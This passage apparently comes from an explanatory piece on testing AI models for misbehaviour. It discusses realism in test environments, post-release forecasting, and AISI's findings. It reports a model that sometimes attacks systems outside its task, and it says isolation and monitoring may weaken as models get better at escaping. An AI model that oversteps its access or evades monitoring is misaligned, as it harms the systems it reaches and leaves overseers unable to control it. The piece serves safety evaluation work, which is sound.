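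Testers can also vary how much the environment looks like a simulation. If the rate stays the same as the environment becomes more realistic, they have more reason to think it will carry over to real use, and if it changes, they learn whether realism raises or lowers it. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers track the riskiest requests after release and update the forecast as they come in, which would make it less vulnerable to changes in what people ask.

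Some decisions don't require an accurate estimate of how often a model misbehaves. A developer who knows that a model sometimes attacks systems outside its task has a reason to limit its access, whether the rate in use is 5% or 35%. AISI notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards should block this behaviour, and that isolating and monitoring the model may also be necessary. But it warns that isolation and monitoring could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee.

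AISI found information from previous incidents valuable in designing its tests, but such information helps most with failures that resemble earlier ones. AISI says that finding failures no previous model has shown is an urgent and open technical question. A tester who doesn't know that a mechanism exists can't deliberately test for it, and may see it only if a model happens to use it during a run.
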